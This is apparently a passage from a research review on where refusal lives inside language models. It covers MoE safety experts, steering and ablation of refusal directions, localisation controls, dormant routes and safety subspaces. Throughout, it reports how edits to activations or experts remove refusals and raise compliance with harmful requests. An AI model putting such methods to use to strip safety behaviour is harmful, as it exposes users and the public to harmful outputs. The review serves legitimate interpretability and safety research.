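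The judge also made mistakes at this boundary. People checked a sample of about 750 replies and agreed with the judge 84.5% of the time on whether a reply was a full answer. Of the 147 replies that people considered non-answers, the judge labeled 56 as full answers. It made the opposite mistake less often, on 39 of the 383 replies that people considered full answers. Compliance rates are therefore probably a little too high for the methods that produced many non-answers.

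### Safety experts compared with other experts

If safety experts produce the refusal, their outputs should provide better steering directions than those of other experts. Marbut and colleagues tested this by steering short replies to 25 harmful prompts, using vectors from either safety experts or randomly chosen other experts. The table gives the average compliance rate for each group.

| Model | No prompt: safety | No prompt: other | Short: safety | Short: other | Long: safety | Long: other |
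|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 32% | 12% | 20% | 10% | 19% | 13% |
| Mixtral | 25% | 23% | 4% | 21% | 6% | 13% |
| OLMoE | 27% | 28% | 33% | 27% | 41% | 41% |

Safety experts did significantly better than other experts only in GPT-OSS-20B. The other experts did better in Mixtral with a system prompt. The averages for OLMoE are hard to interpret because the unsteered model complied with 35% to 64% of requests in the main test. The prompts and reply lengths differed from those in the main test, but the typical expert vector may have made OLMoE less able to answer rather than more willing.

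Other comparisons support the same conclusion. The researchers calculated a refusal score, which estimates how likely each model was to open its reply with a refusal after steering with each expert's vector. If a larger routing difference predicted better steering, experts with larger differences should have had lower refusal scores, giving a negative correlation. The nine correlations ranged from −0.35 to 0.32, and six were positive. In seven of the nine settings, the expert whose vector most resembled the whole-stream direction at the same layer did not qualify as a safety expert.

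These results are evidence against using routing statistics to find steering directions, but they are weaker evidence about which experts produce refusals. An expert's output can contain a refusal signal that the expert did not compute. Suppose the vector entering a layer is (3, 1) for harmful prompts and (1, 1) for harmless ones, and an expert halves its input. Its average outputs are (1.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.5). The difference between them, (1, 0), points in the same direction as the difference between the inputs. Subtracting a large enough multiple of this vector could remove refusals even though the expert only passed the signal on. In most of these experiments, the subtracted vector was many times larger than the expert's normal contribution to the difference between harmful and harmless prompts.

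The method can also miss an expert that does cause refusals. An expert might always output the same vector *w*, which promotes refusal, while the router chooses it only on harmful prompts. Switching this expert off would lower refusal. But when the researchers force it to process both sets of prompts, its average output is *w* on each, so *v*ₑ = *w* − *w* = 0 and steering with *v*ₑ has no effect. The steering vector misses this expert's influence because that influence depends on when the router chooses it. The poor performance of safety experts here therefore does not contradict the fall in refusals that SteerMoE and *SAFEx* obtained by switching such experts off.

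### Counting the first choice or every choice

Routing can look more or less concentrated depending on which expert choices a researcher counts. Marbut and colleagues took the last five tokens of each prompt and counted an expert only when it had the highest score in its layer. By this measure, a few experts in GPT-OSS-20B had sharply different counts on harmful and harmless prompts, as we would expect if the model had safety experts.

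But this model uses four experts per token, and their scores are nearly equal. The first expert had only 1.1 times the weight of the fourth. Together, the top four of the 32 experts held 15% of the routing probability on average, compared with 12.5% (4/32) if it were spread evenly across all experts.

Suppose an expert is one of the four chosen for every token, but ranks first on 60% of harmful tokens and 20% of harmless ones. Counting only first choices gives a difference of 0.4, which would make it look like a strong safety expert. Counting all four choices gives a difference of zero, which describes its influence better because the expert always runs and its weight hardly changes with its rank.

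The researchers measured concentration by entropy, which is low when a few experts account for most of the routing difference and high when many share it. Counting all the chosen experts raised entropy by 38% in GPT-OSS-20B and about 44% in OLMoE, and left it almost unchanged in Mixtral. They conclude that the apparent concentration largely disappears. But entropy summarizes the whole distribution, so some of the same experts could still stand out in the fuller count. SteerMoE's scores avoid the problem of a partial count because Fayyaz and colleagues counted every expert that processed a token.

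The top-ranked expert may be more informative in other models. Athmaram, Rao and Ma (2026) found in *What MoE Routing Controls* that the top expert in Qwen3-30B-A3B usually has a weight of about 0.42, although the model uses eight experts at a time. When they forced experts associated with religion into the chosen set at that weight, the probability of religious words rose to 3.45 times its normal level. Doing the same at a weight of 0.125, an equal share among eight, had no effect. If refusal works similarly, a single expert should matter less in a model like GPT-OSS-20B, where the weights are almost equal.

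Counts from prompts may also miss experts that matter while the model writes. *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs* reports that a model can use nearly the same experts to read prompts with quite different meanings, but that its expert use diverges once it starts to reply. The last five tokens of a prompt are close to the start of a refusal but include none of it.

### Topic as an explanation for the routing

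Researchers have tested topic more directly than any other explanation for the routing differences. Marbut and colleagues took their harmful and harmless prompts from different collections, so the prompts differed in topic as well as harm. This can matter a lot. Zhang and colleagues found that routing differed by only 0.10 between harmful requests and harmless rewrites on similar topics, but by 0.52 between harmful requests and coding requests, and by 0.71 between harmful requests and translation requests. Coding and translation requests, both harmless, differed from each other by 0.41.

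Most of the routing difference between unmatched sets of prompts therefore has little to do with harm. Even the 0.10 may overstate the effect of harm, because the rewriting also changed some of the subject matter. In one pair, a request for help deceiving a boss becomes one for help getting a good job. Comparing two harmless versions of the same request, with equally large changes in wording, would show how much of the 0.10 comes from rewording alone.

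The researchers compared the experts used in refusals and compliant replies. In GPT-OSS-20B, a refusal and a compliant reply to the same request shared an average of 7.92 of their eight most-used experts per layer, while refusals of two different requests shared 5.34. The result is less clear in Qwen3, where the figures were 7.18 and 6.71. The researchers supplied the replies instead of letting the models choose whether to refuse, so some experts could still influence that choice before the first word.

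Evidence from other subjects makes it plausible that routing follows topic. Do, Le and Tran (2026), in *Do Domain-specific Experts exist in MoE-based LLMs?*, looked for mathematics experts in ten models. Their score multiplies how often an expert runs on mathematics questions by how strongly it prefers the tokens that matter most to the model's predictions:

score = frequency on the subject × (share of important tokens − share of common tokens).

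If an expert processes 20% of the tokens in mathematics questions, and 70% of those tokens are important and 30% are common, its score is 0.2 × (0.7 − 0.3) = 0.08. Increasing the weight of the top-scoring expert improved mathematics results in all ten models, by 3% to 45%. Do and colleagues take this as evidence that domain experts exist.

Lasy and colleagues found that each expert serves many unrelated features, and their account is compatible with these gains. Topics that seldom occur together can share an expert without interfering, so an expert could be valuable for mathematics and also handle something quite different. By the same reasoning, an expert that responds to requests about weapons could help with those requests and have other uses, without having any special role in refusing.

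An expert that responds to a topic also doesn't necessarily make the model write about it. Athmaram and colleagues identified the experts in each layer that most often processed Chinese words about religion, then routed English text through them. The probability of English religious words rose to 0.83%, about seven times the 0.12% seen with random experts. Experts matched for how often they run or for the size of their output did not reproduce the effect, so it depended on the particular experts chosen. Yet routing text through a topic's experts changed the generated text very little. Of the nine topics tested, only religion and money showed a strong response.

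Routing had a much larger effect on format. When the researchers sent the colon in a piece of computer code through the experts normally used for the colon in clock times, digits rose from 9% to 79% of the following text. With random experts, digits made up 2%. Steering only the first four tokens still produced 60% digits, apparently because each digit makes another digit more likely.

Refusal may be more like format than topic in this respect, because an opening such as "I cannot" makes the rest of a refusal likely. If so, a small change in routing just before the reply could have a large effect. This is a conjecture, since Athmaram and colleagues did not test refusal.

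### Harm recognition

Marbut and colleagues suggest another reason why safety experts make poor sources of steering directions. The experts they identified by counting routing choices may mostly be ones that respond to harm, while the most effective directions come from experts that control the response. This is plausible because Zhao and colleagues separated harm from refusal in other models. But distinguishing the two roles would require counting the router's choices on harmful requests that the model answers and on harmless ones that it refuses.

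*Routing-Aware Safety Alignment for Mixture-of-Experts Models* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to such a test. It pairs harmful requests that a model refused with disguised versions that the model answered. Both versions have the same harmful aim, so the aim can't explain a difference in routing, but the disguise still could, because it changes the wording and style. The paper's "safety-critical" experts run more often when the model answers, which makes them nearly the opposite of SteerMoE's safe experts.

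Liang and colleagues provide evidence that refusals can depend on routing. In a preliminary experiment, they fine-tuned all the parameters of a model to make it safer. When they restored the original routing, the improvement collapsed. Much of the new safety behaviour therefore depended on sending harmful requests to different experts rather than on changing what the experts do. The result concerns extra safety training, so the original models' refusals may work differently.

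### Attention and the rest of the stream

The gap between whole-stream and expert-level steering suggests that some of the refusal signal lies outside the experts. Marbut and colleagues propose that experts hold the refusals learned in training, while attention carries instructions from the system prompt. This would help explain why Llama 2 still refused many requests under its system prompt after Arditi and colleagues had removed the refusal direction. But the proposal relies on expert-level steering weakening under safety prompts, and after the baseline correction this weakening is clear only in GPT-OSS-20B.

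The gap does not isolate attention either, because the residual stream also contains the outputs of experts in earlier layers, which expert-level steering at one layer leaves out. Shi, Chen and Shen (2026) separated attention from the experts more directly in *How Fragile Is Safety Alignment at Frontier Scale?* They found that in a model with 320 billion parameters, neither alone accounted for most of the effect on refusal.

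That result would make sense if attention and experts worked in sequence. In an experiment on factual knowledge, *Decoding Knowledge Attribution in Mixture-of-Experts* (2025) suppressed one attention head in a Qwen model, and the average routing probability of the top four experts fell by 54%. In a complementary test, forcing the model to use one relevant expert recovered 85% of its original score. If refusals depend on a similar sequence, attention could determine which experts run and those experts could supply part of the signal, so refusal could not be attributed to either alone.

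### Steering also changes which experts run

Steering the residual stream can itself alter the routing. If *h* is the vector entering the router, *W* the router's matrix and *u* the added vector, the new scores are

*W*(*h* + *u*) = *Wh* + *Wu*.

Suppose four experts, A to D, have scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1, and the router picks A and B. If *Wu* is (−1.5, 0, 1.5, 0), the scores become 0.5, 1, 1.5 and −1, and the router picks B and C. Any change in refusal could then come from the steering vector, the removal of A or the addition of C.

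Zhang and colleagues separated these effects in Mixtral by steering the model while keeping its original choice of experts. Across four steering methods, average compliance was 9.5% when the routing could change and 51.8% when it could not. Unsteered Mixtral complied with 12% of requests in the paper's main tests, so steering had essentially no effect unless the routing was fixed. Mixtral can evidently stop refusing while using the same experts as before, and in this experiment changing experts interfered with the steering.

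Marbut and colleagues, by contrast, raised Mixtral's compliance to between 77% and 92% with whole-stream steering, without controlling the routing. The two studies used different judges and had different unsteered rates, but the type of steering more likely explains such a large gap. Zhang and colleagues steered at many layers, which probably disturbs the later routers more than an edit at a single layer does. Marbut and colleagues do not report which experts the router chose during steering, so some of the compliance they measured could still have come from a change of experts.

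## Does changing refusal at a place show that it lives there?

Most experiments on refusal rely on the same reasoning. Researchers pick a place in the network with a method such as a probe, a difference in means or a count of the router's choices. They edit the activations there and, if the model then refuses more or less often, conclude that refusal is located there.

Changing refusal by editing one place shows that refusal lives there only if the same kind of edit would have failed elsewhere. If edits at most places change refusal, success at the chosen place is little evidence that refusal lives there. Wang and Veitch tested this condition for truthfulness in Alpaca-7B. They did not test refusal, but they list the 2024 refusal paper among those that treat a successful edit as evidence of location.

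### Truthfulness in sixteen attention heads

Earlier research had traced truthfulness to 16 of the model's 1,024 attention heads. To repeat that work, Wang and Veitch used TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that people often get wrong because of common misconceptions. Each question comes with several true and false answers. They trained a probe on each head's output to tell whether the model had read a true or a false answer, and kept the 16 heads with the most accurate probes.

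The standard edit adds a vector to the output of each chosen head while the model generates text. The vector is the head's average output after true answers minus its average output after false ones, scaled by how much the outputs vary along that direction. Judge models scored the replies for truthfulness and informativeness, since a model can avoid falsehoods by giving useless replies.

For comparison, the researchers applied the standard edit to 16 random sets of 16 heads. Editing the heads picked by probes worked much better (*p* = 1.6 × 10⁻⁸), and editing random heads often had no noticeable effect, which suggests that the chosen heads are special.

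But the same activations determined which heads to edit and what to add to them. If a head's outputs barely differ between true and false answers, the difference between their averages is mostly noise, and adding it won't make a model truthful. Editing a randomly chosen head could therefore fail because the vector is poor, even if a better vector would work at the same head.

Wang and Veitch therefore searched for the best edit at each place, using preference optimisation to make true answers more likely relative to false ones. The edit changes the residual stream after a layer by

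(*a* · *o*) × Σ *W*ₕ*b*ₕ,

where the sum covers the chosen heads, *o* contains the outputs of all the heads in the layer, and *W*ₕ is the matrix that carries head *h*'s output into the stream. Training sets *a* and *b*. The vectors *b*ₕ determine what to add, and *a* · *o* determines how much, depending on the text. As an upper limit, the researchers ran the same training with no restriction to particular heads.

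Optimised edits at the 16 chosen heads came close to that limit. But optimised edits at the same random heads that had done so badly before were often just as good. Of 24 random heads tested one at a time, five matched the best result, and none of the five had an accurate probe.

If those 24 heads are typical, an optimised edit would work at about 200 of the 1,024, though a sample this small leaves the number very uncertain. If truthfulness is located in one head, and an optimised edit always works there and also works at a fifth of the other heads, then a successful edit at a given head raises the chance that it is the right one from 1 in 1,024 to only about 1 in 206.

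Edits to many different heads can work because all heads write to the same residual stream. In Alpaca, a single head can write through its own matrix along up to 128 independent directions of the stream's 4,096, and later layers receive only the sum. A successful edit to a head therefore shows that later layers respond to something the head can write, but not that the head normally writes it.

The single-head edits are not entirely local. The method restricts *b* to the chosen head but leaves *a* unrestricted, so the strength of the edit can depend on what the other 31 heads in the layer have computed. This doesn't make the original inference valid, because *a* was also unrestricted in the optimised edits at the probe-picked heads.

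The probe-picked heads still had a slight advantage on multiple-choice questions, which measure the probability the model assigns to each supplied answer. These heads may therefore matter more for identifying true answers than for generating them, a difference similar to that between recognising harm and refusing. Wang and Veitch do not consider this rigorous evidence of localisation either.

### Where facts are traced and where edits work

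Researchers had already found a similar mismatch for factual knowledge. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) studied 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, gets right. They located each fact by causal tracing, which first adds noise to the name of the subject. With noise on "Space Needle", for example, the probability that the model answers "Seattle" falls from 0.923 to 0.001. They then copied activations from a run without noise into the noisy one, a few layers at a time. The layers whose activations restore the right answer presumably carry the fact.

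They also tried to replace each fact by editing one feed-forward network, and compared the edit's success with the tracing result for the same layer. If edits worked best where the fact was stored, the two should be positively correlated. At layer 6, where such edits are usually made, the correlation was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing result raised this to 94.8%.

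These figures partly reflect a ceiling effect, because the average edit score was above 96% at every tested layer except the last, which left little variation for tracing to explain. But if edits succeed at almost every layer, their success can't be used to locate where a fact is stored. Hase and colleagues also tried other kinds of edit, designed to resemble causal tracing more closely, but tracing still explained only about 3% more of the variation. They conclude that tracing shows which activations carry a fact, but not where an edit can best change it.

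A failed edit doesn't settle where a behavior lives either. *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (2026) examines sign errors in mathematics. In a Qwen model, some layers write a minus sign into the answer and others counteract them. Steering did not target the counteracting layers, which may be why it only partly disrupted correct negative answers. Judging by the steering result alone, a researcher would have underestimated the role of the steered layers.

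### Can an edit use a route that the model does not?

An edit can produce the expected behaviour through a part of the network that is normally inactive. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, illustrate this with a network that copies its input, *x*, to its output. It has three hidden units with activations (*x*, 0, *x*), and its output is

0 × first unit + 2 × second unit + 1 × third unit = *x*.

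The first unit varies with the input but cannot affect the output. The second could affect the output but is always zero, so it is dormant. The third carries the input's effect to the output.

Suppose a researcher runs the network on 1 and patches in part of the activation from a run on 5. The activations are (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5). Patching the third unit gives (1, 0, 5) and an output of 5, as expected. Patching along the direction (0.71, 0.71, 0), which leaves out the third unit, also gives 5. The projections of the two activations onto this direction are 0.71 and 3.54, so the patch adds 2.83 times the direction, or (2, 2, 0). The activation becomes (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The patch picks up the difference between the inputs from the first unit, but it changes the output through the second, which the network never uses.

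Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 Small. The model is given a sentence in which Mary and John visit a shop and John hands someone some milk, and it has to name Mary as the recipient. The researchers trained a direction in the feed-forward network of layer 8 so that patching along it would make the model act as if the two names had swapped places. Earlier research had found that this network contributed little to the task. The patch removed 46.7% of the model's preference for the right name over the wrong one, but only 13.5% when the researchers dropped the part of the direction that cannot affect the feed-forward network's output. Copying all the feed-forward activations slightly strengthened the preference for the right name.

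A direction trained in the residual stream did much better. It removed 140.7% of the preference, so the model came to favour the wrong name, and it still removed 127.5% after a comparable reduction. Makelov and colleagues recommend searching in the residual stream because everything that earlier layers compute for a token passes through it. They also suggest that dormant routes explain why factual edits succeed in layers that don't store the fact.

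*A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) objects that the test for dormant routes also rejects directions that a network uses. In the copying network, it splits the third unit's direction, (0, 0, 1), into a part that cannot affect the output, (0, −0.4, 0.8), and a remainder, (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching along the remainder raises the output only from 1 to 1.8, so the third unit seems to fail the test.

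That result depends on leaving the remainder at its original length of about 0.45. Makelov and colleagues rescale such vectors to length one. Wu and colleagues expected rescaling to make the third unit do even worse, but the output becomes 5, so the unit passes the test. The suspect direction, (0.71, 0.71, 0), also passes, because its remainder also points along (0, 2, 1), the only direction that affects this output. Without rescaling, the suspect direction gives 2.6 and outperforms the third unit. Wu and colleagues are therefore right that the test cannot distinguish the two directions in this network, but not for the reason they give in their example.

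They also consider the GPT-2 evidence weak, because patching along the feed-forward direction changed the predicted name in only 4.2% of cases. Makelov and colleagues had argued that several components, each shifting the preference by about half, could together change the answer. The disagreement over GPT-2 is partly about whether a shift in probability counts as evidence when the answer stays the same.

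### A test with planted routes

In a real network, nobody knows in advance which routes are dormant. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, solved this problem by adding routes to four language models with up to 7 billion parameters. The added routes were inactive on every test prompt, so they did not change the models' answers. Liu and Chen could then disable these routes to see which successful edits had depended on them.

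Optimised edits often worked through the planted routes. Three kinds of route drive neurons outside their usual range. When directions were trained with these routes present, 81% to 100% of their successes on a task about choosing "he" or "she" came mainly through them. Strong edits could also work this way. When directions trained on the original models were applied at up to four times the normal strength, 39% to 63% of their successes on the pronoun task in the two Pythia models relied mainly on these routes.

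Liu and Chen also examined unmodified models, because planting routes shows what could go wrong but not how often. After each successful edit, they reset unusual neuron activity to see how much of the effect disappeared. When the edit added a difference in means, at most 0.2% of successes depended heavily on unusual activity. The main exception was an optimised search in Qwen2.5-7B that was not allowed to use the most obvious directions. About 30% of its successes on subject-verb agreement depended on such activity.

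The check detected 80% to 94% of the successes that came through planted routes with unusual neuron activity, but at most 2.6% of those that came through planted routes where every neuron stayed within its usual range and only the combination was unnatural. The tasks also involved grammar, pronouns and names, with one-word answers, and refusal could behave differently.

### How well protected are the refusal results?

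Refusal directions are usually computed as a difference in means and are not trained to change the model's output. This makes them less likely to act through dormant routes. In the copying network, the difference in means between inputs averaging 5 and inputs averaging 1 is (4, 0, 4). The second entry is zero because the dormant unit has the same value for both sets. In general, prompts do not differ along a dormant direction, so a difference in means leaves that direction out. Refusal directions found by gradient descent are trained to change the output, so they can include a dormant direction.

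The protection applies only where the edit takes place, so adding a large vector can still push neurons in later layers into an unusual state. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) found that even simple mean-difference patches move activations away from those the model normally produces. This deviation is harmless if it doesn't affect what later layers compute. Liu and Chen's results suggest that the deviation caused by mean-difference patches is usually harmless, at least on their tasks and as far as their check can detect.

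Ablation has no effect unless the activation already extends along the direction, whereas an optimised vector can write new information into the stream from almost anywhere. But ablation can also use a dormant route. In the copying network, ablating (0.71, 0.71, 0) from (5, 0, 5) leaves (2.5, −2.5, 5), which weakens the signal in the first unit and writes one into the second. The output is 2 × (−2.5) + 5 = 0, the same as if the researcher had removed the third unit. Protection against using a dormant route therefore comes mainly from how researchers obtain the direction, and ablation adds less protection than it seems to.

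Choosing one vector from many reintroduces some optimisation. Arditi and colleagues considered only candidates that came from the first 80% of the layers and passed their checks on harmless prompts, then kept the one whose ablation lowered refusal most on the validation prompts.

Selecting a direction this way allows much less fitting to the data than training one. In a model with 32 layers and five template tokens, the last condition leaves roughly 130 candidates. Choosing one of them takes about seven yes-or-no decisions, whereas training a direction in a stream of 4,096 entries adjusts 4,096 numbers. The researchers also measured the final effect on prompts that were not used for selection. A lucky choice among ineffective vectors would not have made 13 models stop refusing most harmful requests.

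Researchers choose the layer where the edit works best, which weakens any claim about that layer. Arditi and colleagues also chose only from the first 80% of layers, because removing a direction near the end of the network might stop refusals simply by blocking a word such as "I". Their procedure therefore could not have placed refusal in the last fifth of the layers.

Wang and Veitch's main result also applies to edits that use a difference in means. Their standard edit was one, and it made 16 heads look special until they optimised the edits elsewhere. Likewise, a refusal vector from one layer may work better than a vector from another because it is a better estimate. The refusal experiments support the claim that information models carry along the chosen direction affects whether they refuse, but they do not show that other directions or components would do worse under equally good edits.

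### Controls for a localisation claim

Six controls would make a localisation claim about refusal much stronger. The table lists refusal studies that ran some version of each.

| Control | Explanation it tests | Refusal studies with a version of it |
|---|---|---|
| Equally optimised edits elsewhere | Other places work just as well | Wollschläger and colleagues (other directions); Marbut and colleagues (other experts, without optimisation) |
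| Random directions or parts of equal size | Any disturbance of this size works | Winninger; Kompella and Mahajan; Reblitz-Richardson; Prakash and colleagues; Dahlke and colleagues |
| Removal of everything else | The place works only with help from other parts | Siu and colleagues (one direction, earlier components only) |
| Graded doses | The effect appears only when the edit breaks the model | Marshall and colleagues; Joad and colleagues; Wollschläger and colleagues; Marbut and colleagues |
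| Harmless prompts | The edit changes replies in general | Arditi and colleagues; Wollschläger and colleagues; Joad and colleagues; Fayyaz and colleagues; Dahlke and colleagues |
| Prediction of refusals in the unaltered model | The model does not normally use the place | Zhao and colleagues; Kompella and Mahajan; Arditi and colleagues (one model) |

The comparison with other places is the most demanding because the researcher has to fit a new edit at each one. When te Lintelo and colleagues moved their adjustments to other experts without refitting them, the benefit vanished, which made the original experts look special. Marbut and colleagues calculated a separate vector for every expert they compared, and safety experts had a clear advantage in only one of three models. Wollschläger and colleagues optimised new directions and found several that controlled refusal. These studies edited different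 things, so they do not form a single trend, but they fit Wang and Veitch's finding that a place looks less special when other places get equally good edits.

A random control should resemble the chosen place in other respects. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) compares components of Qwen3-1.7B with random ones of the same kind from the same layers. It found that 24 of 476 components recovered 91% of the effect that a cue in the prompt has on the model's decision, 2.85 times as much as the random ones. A similar analysis of the model's explanation for its decision gave a ratio of 2.42. But on a separate set of prompts the ratio was 1.85 and the effect was 0.57 standard deviations, both below the threshold of 2 that the researchers had fixed beforehand. Components that matter for almost any output can score well without carrying the information in question.

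Removing everything else tests whether a place is strictly sufficient for refusal, but a complete test is difficult because the model needs its other activations to write a coherent reply. Siu and colleagues came closest when they ablated the refusal direction only from the components they had excluded. Varying the strength of an intervention helps detect such damage to the model. If refusals change steadily with strength while replies stay coherent, damage is a less likely explanation than if refusals change only at the strength where the model starts producing nonsense.

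Editing a place in the model cannot show whether it matters when nobody intervenes, but testing whether activations there predict refusal can help answer that question. If the place does matter, its activations should differ between requests that the model refuses and equally harmful ones that it answers. Arditi and colleagues ran a related test on Qwen 1.8B with 128 harmful requests that it refused. Adding a particular string of text to the requests stopped the refusals, and the last-token activations' similarity to the refusal direction fell to about the level for harmless requests. Random strings of the same length left the similarity high. Similarity to the direction thus changed with refusal without any edit to the activations, but the test used only one string, which may also have weakened the model's representation of the requests as harmful.

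A probe can predict refusal from activations that nothing later in the model uses, so prediction has to be paired with an edit. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) tests how a model updates a stored state in tasks based on two small algebraic groups. For one group, cutting a single attention connection in layer 22 removed 94% of the measured effect. Cutting matched connections preserved the effect, restoring the original connection brought it back, and the result held on separate data. For the other group, cutting any single component removed at most 24% of the effect, and cutting a route of four connections removed 68.7%. The same tests can therefore locate one computation precisely and a very similar one only partially, across several connections.

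## Is refusal separable from the rest of the model?

A part of the model that passes every test for localising refusal may also have other functions, so whether refusal is a module is a separate question. A module is a part that researchers can change without changing the model's other abilities, and whose function no other part shares. The spell-checker in a word processor is a module in this sense, because a user can switch it off and still print a document, and nothing else in the program checks spelling.

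Removing a component can leave other functions intact without disabling the target function, or it can disable the target function along with others. If a program had two spell-checkers, removing one would leave printing intact, but neither would be solely responsible for checking spelling. If the spell-checker and autocomplete shared a dictionary, deleting the dictionary would break both.

Some evidence counts against refusal being a separate module. Ablating a direction in Gemma removes its refusals of harmful content, but the model still refuses many unclear requests, so that direction does not account for all of its refusals. The neurons that *Towards Understanding Safety Alignment* links to safety also overlap with those for helpfulness.

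### What else changes when a model stops refusing?

Arditi and colleagues found that ablating the refusal direction barely changed most benchmark scores but lowered scores on TruthfulQA, a test built on common misconceptions. Wollschläger and colleagues measured this drop in seven models, comparing the usual difference-in-means direction with one they had optimised.

| Model | TruthfulQA score, unaltered | Usual direction ablated | Optimised direction ablated |
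|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 55.8 | 47.8 | 51.4 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 61.1 | 52.8 | 56.7 |
| Llama 3 8B | 52.8 | 48.7 | 51.0 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 46.5 | 42.9 | 44.0 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 57.2 | 54.2 | 54.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 63.1 | 58.7 | 60.0 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 70.8 | 63.3 | 67.9 |

The usual direction lowered the models' scores by an average of 5.6 points and the optimised one by 3.1. Since both remove refusals about equally well, some of the drop comes from the usual direction being imprecise and not from the removal of refusal. In Gemma 2 9B, imprecision accounts for at least 3.9 of the 8.3 points lost.

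The remaining 4.4 points are harder to explain. The search for the optimised direction used harmless instructions from Alpaca, which mostly contains everyday tasks. The search also took its target replies from the usual direction, so it may have copied some of that direction's side effects. A search with better targets might lose fewer points.

But part of the drop in TruthfulQA accuracy could be a direct result of removing refusal. Arditi and colleagues noted that many TruthfulQA questions concern misinformation, stereotypes and conspiracy theories, which are close to subjects that models refuse. A good answer often has to contradict the question, and the refusal direction seems to affect contradiction too. After Zhao and colleagues added this direction, a model answered "No" when asked whether a request to build a bomb could cause harm. If refusal and contradiction share a direction, no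 edit along it could remove one without affecting the other. Researchers could check this by comparing the drop on questions whose true answer denies a premise with the drop on other questions.

Another reason the effect on other benchmarks is small is that researchers select edits with small side effects. Wollschläger and colleagues found that in many models, especially those in the Qwen2.5 family, most candidate differences in means were unusable because their side effects were too large. Siu and colleagues avoided most of the MMLU loss in Phi-4-Mini only by restricting the ablation. A typical edit to refusal may therefore do considerable damage. Still, the first condition for a module requires only that some edit spare the other abilities, and for most benchmarks one does.

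### Is there a safety subspace in the weights?

Ablation tests whether refusal can be separated from the rest of a finished model while it runs. If safety also had its own part of the weights, developers could protect it during further training by leaving that part unchanged. In *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) looked for such a part in five Llama and Qwen models and did not find one.

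They began with the change that chat training makes to each weight matrix,

Δ = *W*(chat model) − *W*(base model).

A standard decomposition splits Δ into perpendicular directions, ordered by how much of the change each accounts for, and the leading ones are the obvious candidates for a safety subspace. The researchers fine-tuned each chat model twice, once on mathematics problems and once on harmful answers, and kept only the part of each new change that lay along the leading directions. If these directions were specific to safety, the part kept should preserve much of the effect of the harmful training and little of the effect of the mathematics training.

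The table gives the share of each effect, calculated from the researchers' scores, that remained when they kept a quarter of the directions. For example, harmful training raised the harmfulness score of Qwen2.5 1.5B from 1.55 to 2.09 on a five-point scale, a rise of 0.54. When the researchers kept the leading directions, the score was 1.80, a rise of 0.25, or 46% of the full rise.

| Model | Mathematics: leading directions | Mathematics: random directions | Harmfulness: leading directions | Harmfulness: random directions |
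|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 43% | 21% | 46% | 19% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 35% | 17% | 39% | 20% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 27% | 18% | 35% | 4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0% | 14% | 32% | 12% |
| Llama 2 7B | 40% | 30% | 36% | 10% |

Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that the leading directions amplify useful and harmful training alike, so they reflect general learning. The two smallest models fit this conclusion well. In the three larger ones, the leading directions helped harmful training much more than they helped mathematics. The mathematics figures are rough, because the published accuracies are given to two decimal places and Qwen2.5 7B gained only seven percentage points. Still, the results for the larger models do not rule out a subspace that is partly specific to safety.

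A second test mixed harmful examples into the mathematics data, at 20% of the total, and removed the leading directions from the resulting change. Harmfulness fell, but so did mathematics accuracy. Removing these directions reduced accuracy more than removing random ones, with no clear extra benefit for safety.

The researchers also compared the directions that different kinds of training change most. For two sets of perpendicular unit vectors, collected in matrices *Q*₁ and *Q*₂, they computed

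overlap = ‖*Q*₁ᵀ*Q*₂‖² / min(*k*₁, *k*₂),

where *k*₁ and *k*₂ are the numbers of vectors in the sets. The overlap is 0 for perpendicular subspaces and 1 when one subspace contains the other. Chat training and harmful training push safety in opposite directions, so a safety subspace should show up as a large overlap between their changes. The largest overlap was instead between harmful training and mathematics training. However, both of those started from the same chat model and used the same settings, which may have made their changes more alike.

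By the same measure, activations on harmful prompts overlap heavily with activations on mathematics problems. This is limited evidence against a refusal direction, because two kinds of prompt can use the same subspace and still differ along one direction within it. Suppose two harmful prompts give activations (5, 1) and (5, −1), and two harmless ones give (−5, 1) and (−5, −1). Each pair spans the whole plane, so the overlap is 1, yet the sign of the first entry separates the harmful prompts from the harmless ones.

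Ponkshe and colleagues accept that steering works and that a given model has directions that strongly affect refusal. They deny that these directions form a subspace that is specific to safety and stays stable as training continues. A developer would need such a subspace to protect refusal during later training, but a researcher can control refusal in one finished model without it.

### Did safety training build the mechanism?

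Kissane and colleagues reported in *Base LLMs Refuse Too* (2024) that base models already refuse some harmful requests, which is evidence against the idea that safety training adds refusal as a separate module. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) tested three base models on 250 harmless XSTest prompts and counted the replies containing refusal phrases. Ordinary fine-tuning on a mixture of harmless instructions and safety examples raised the refusal rate from 0.4% to 36.0% for Gemma-2-9B, from 6.0% to 59.6% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 17.2% to 62.4% for Qwen3-8B. So training greatly increased a behaviour that was already present in at least two of them.

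The evidence is mixed on whether base models have refusal directions. Arditi and colleagues found their refusal directions in base models, but Labunets found that the direction in OLMo 2 1B was negligible in the base model and present after supervised fine-tuning. The amount of refusal in the pretraining text may differ between models, since recent internet text includes many chatbot replies.

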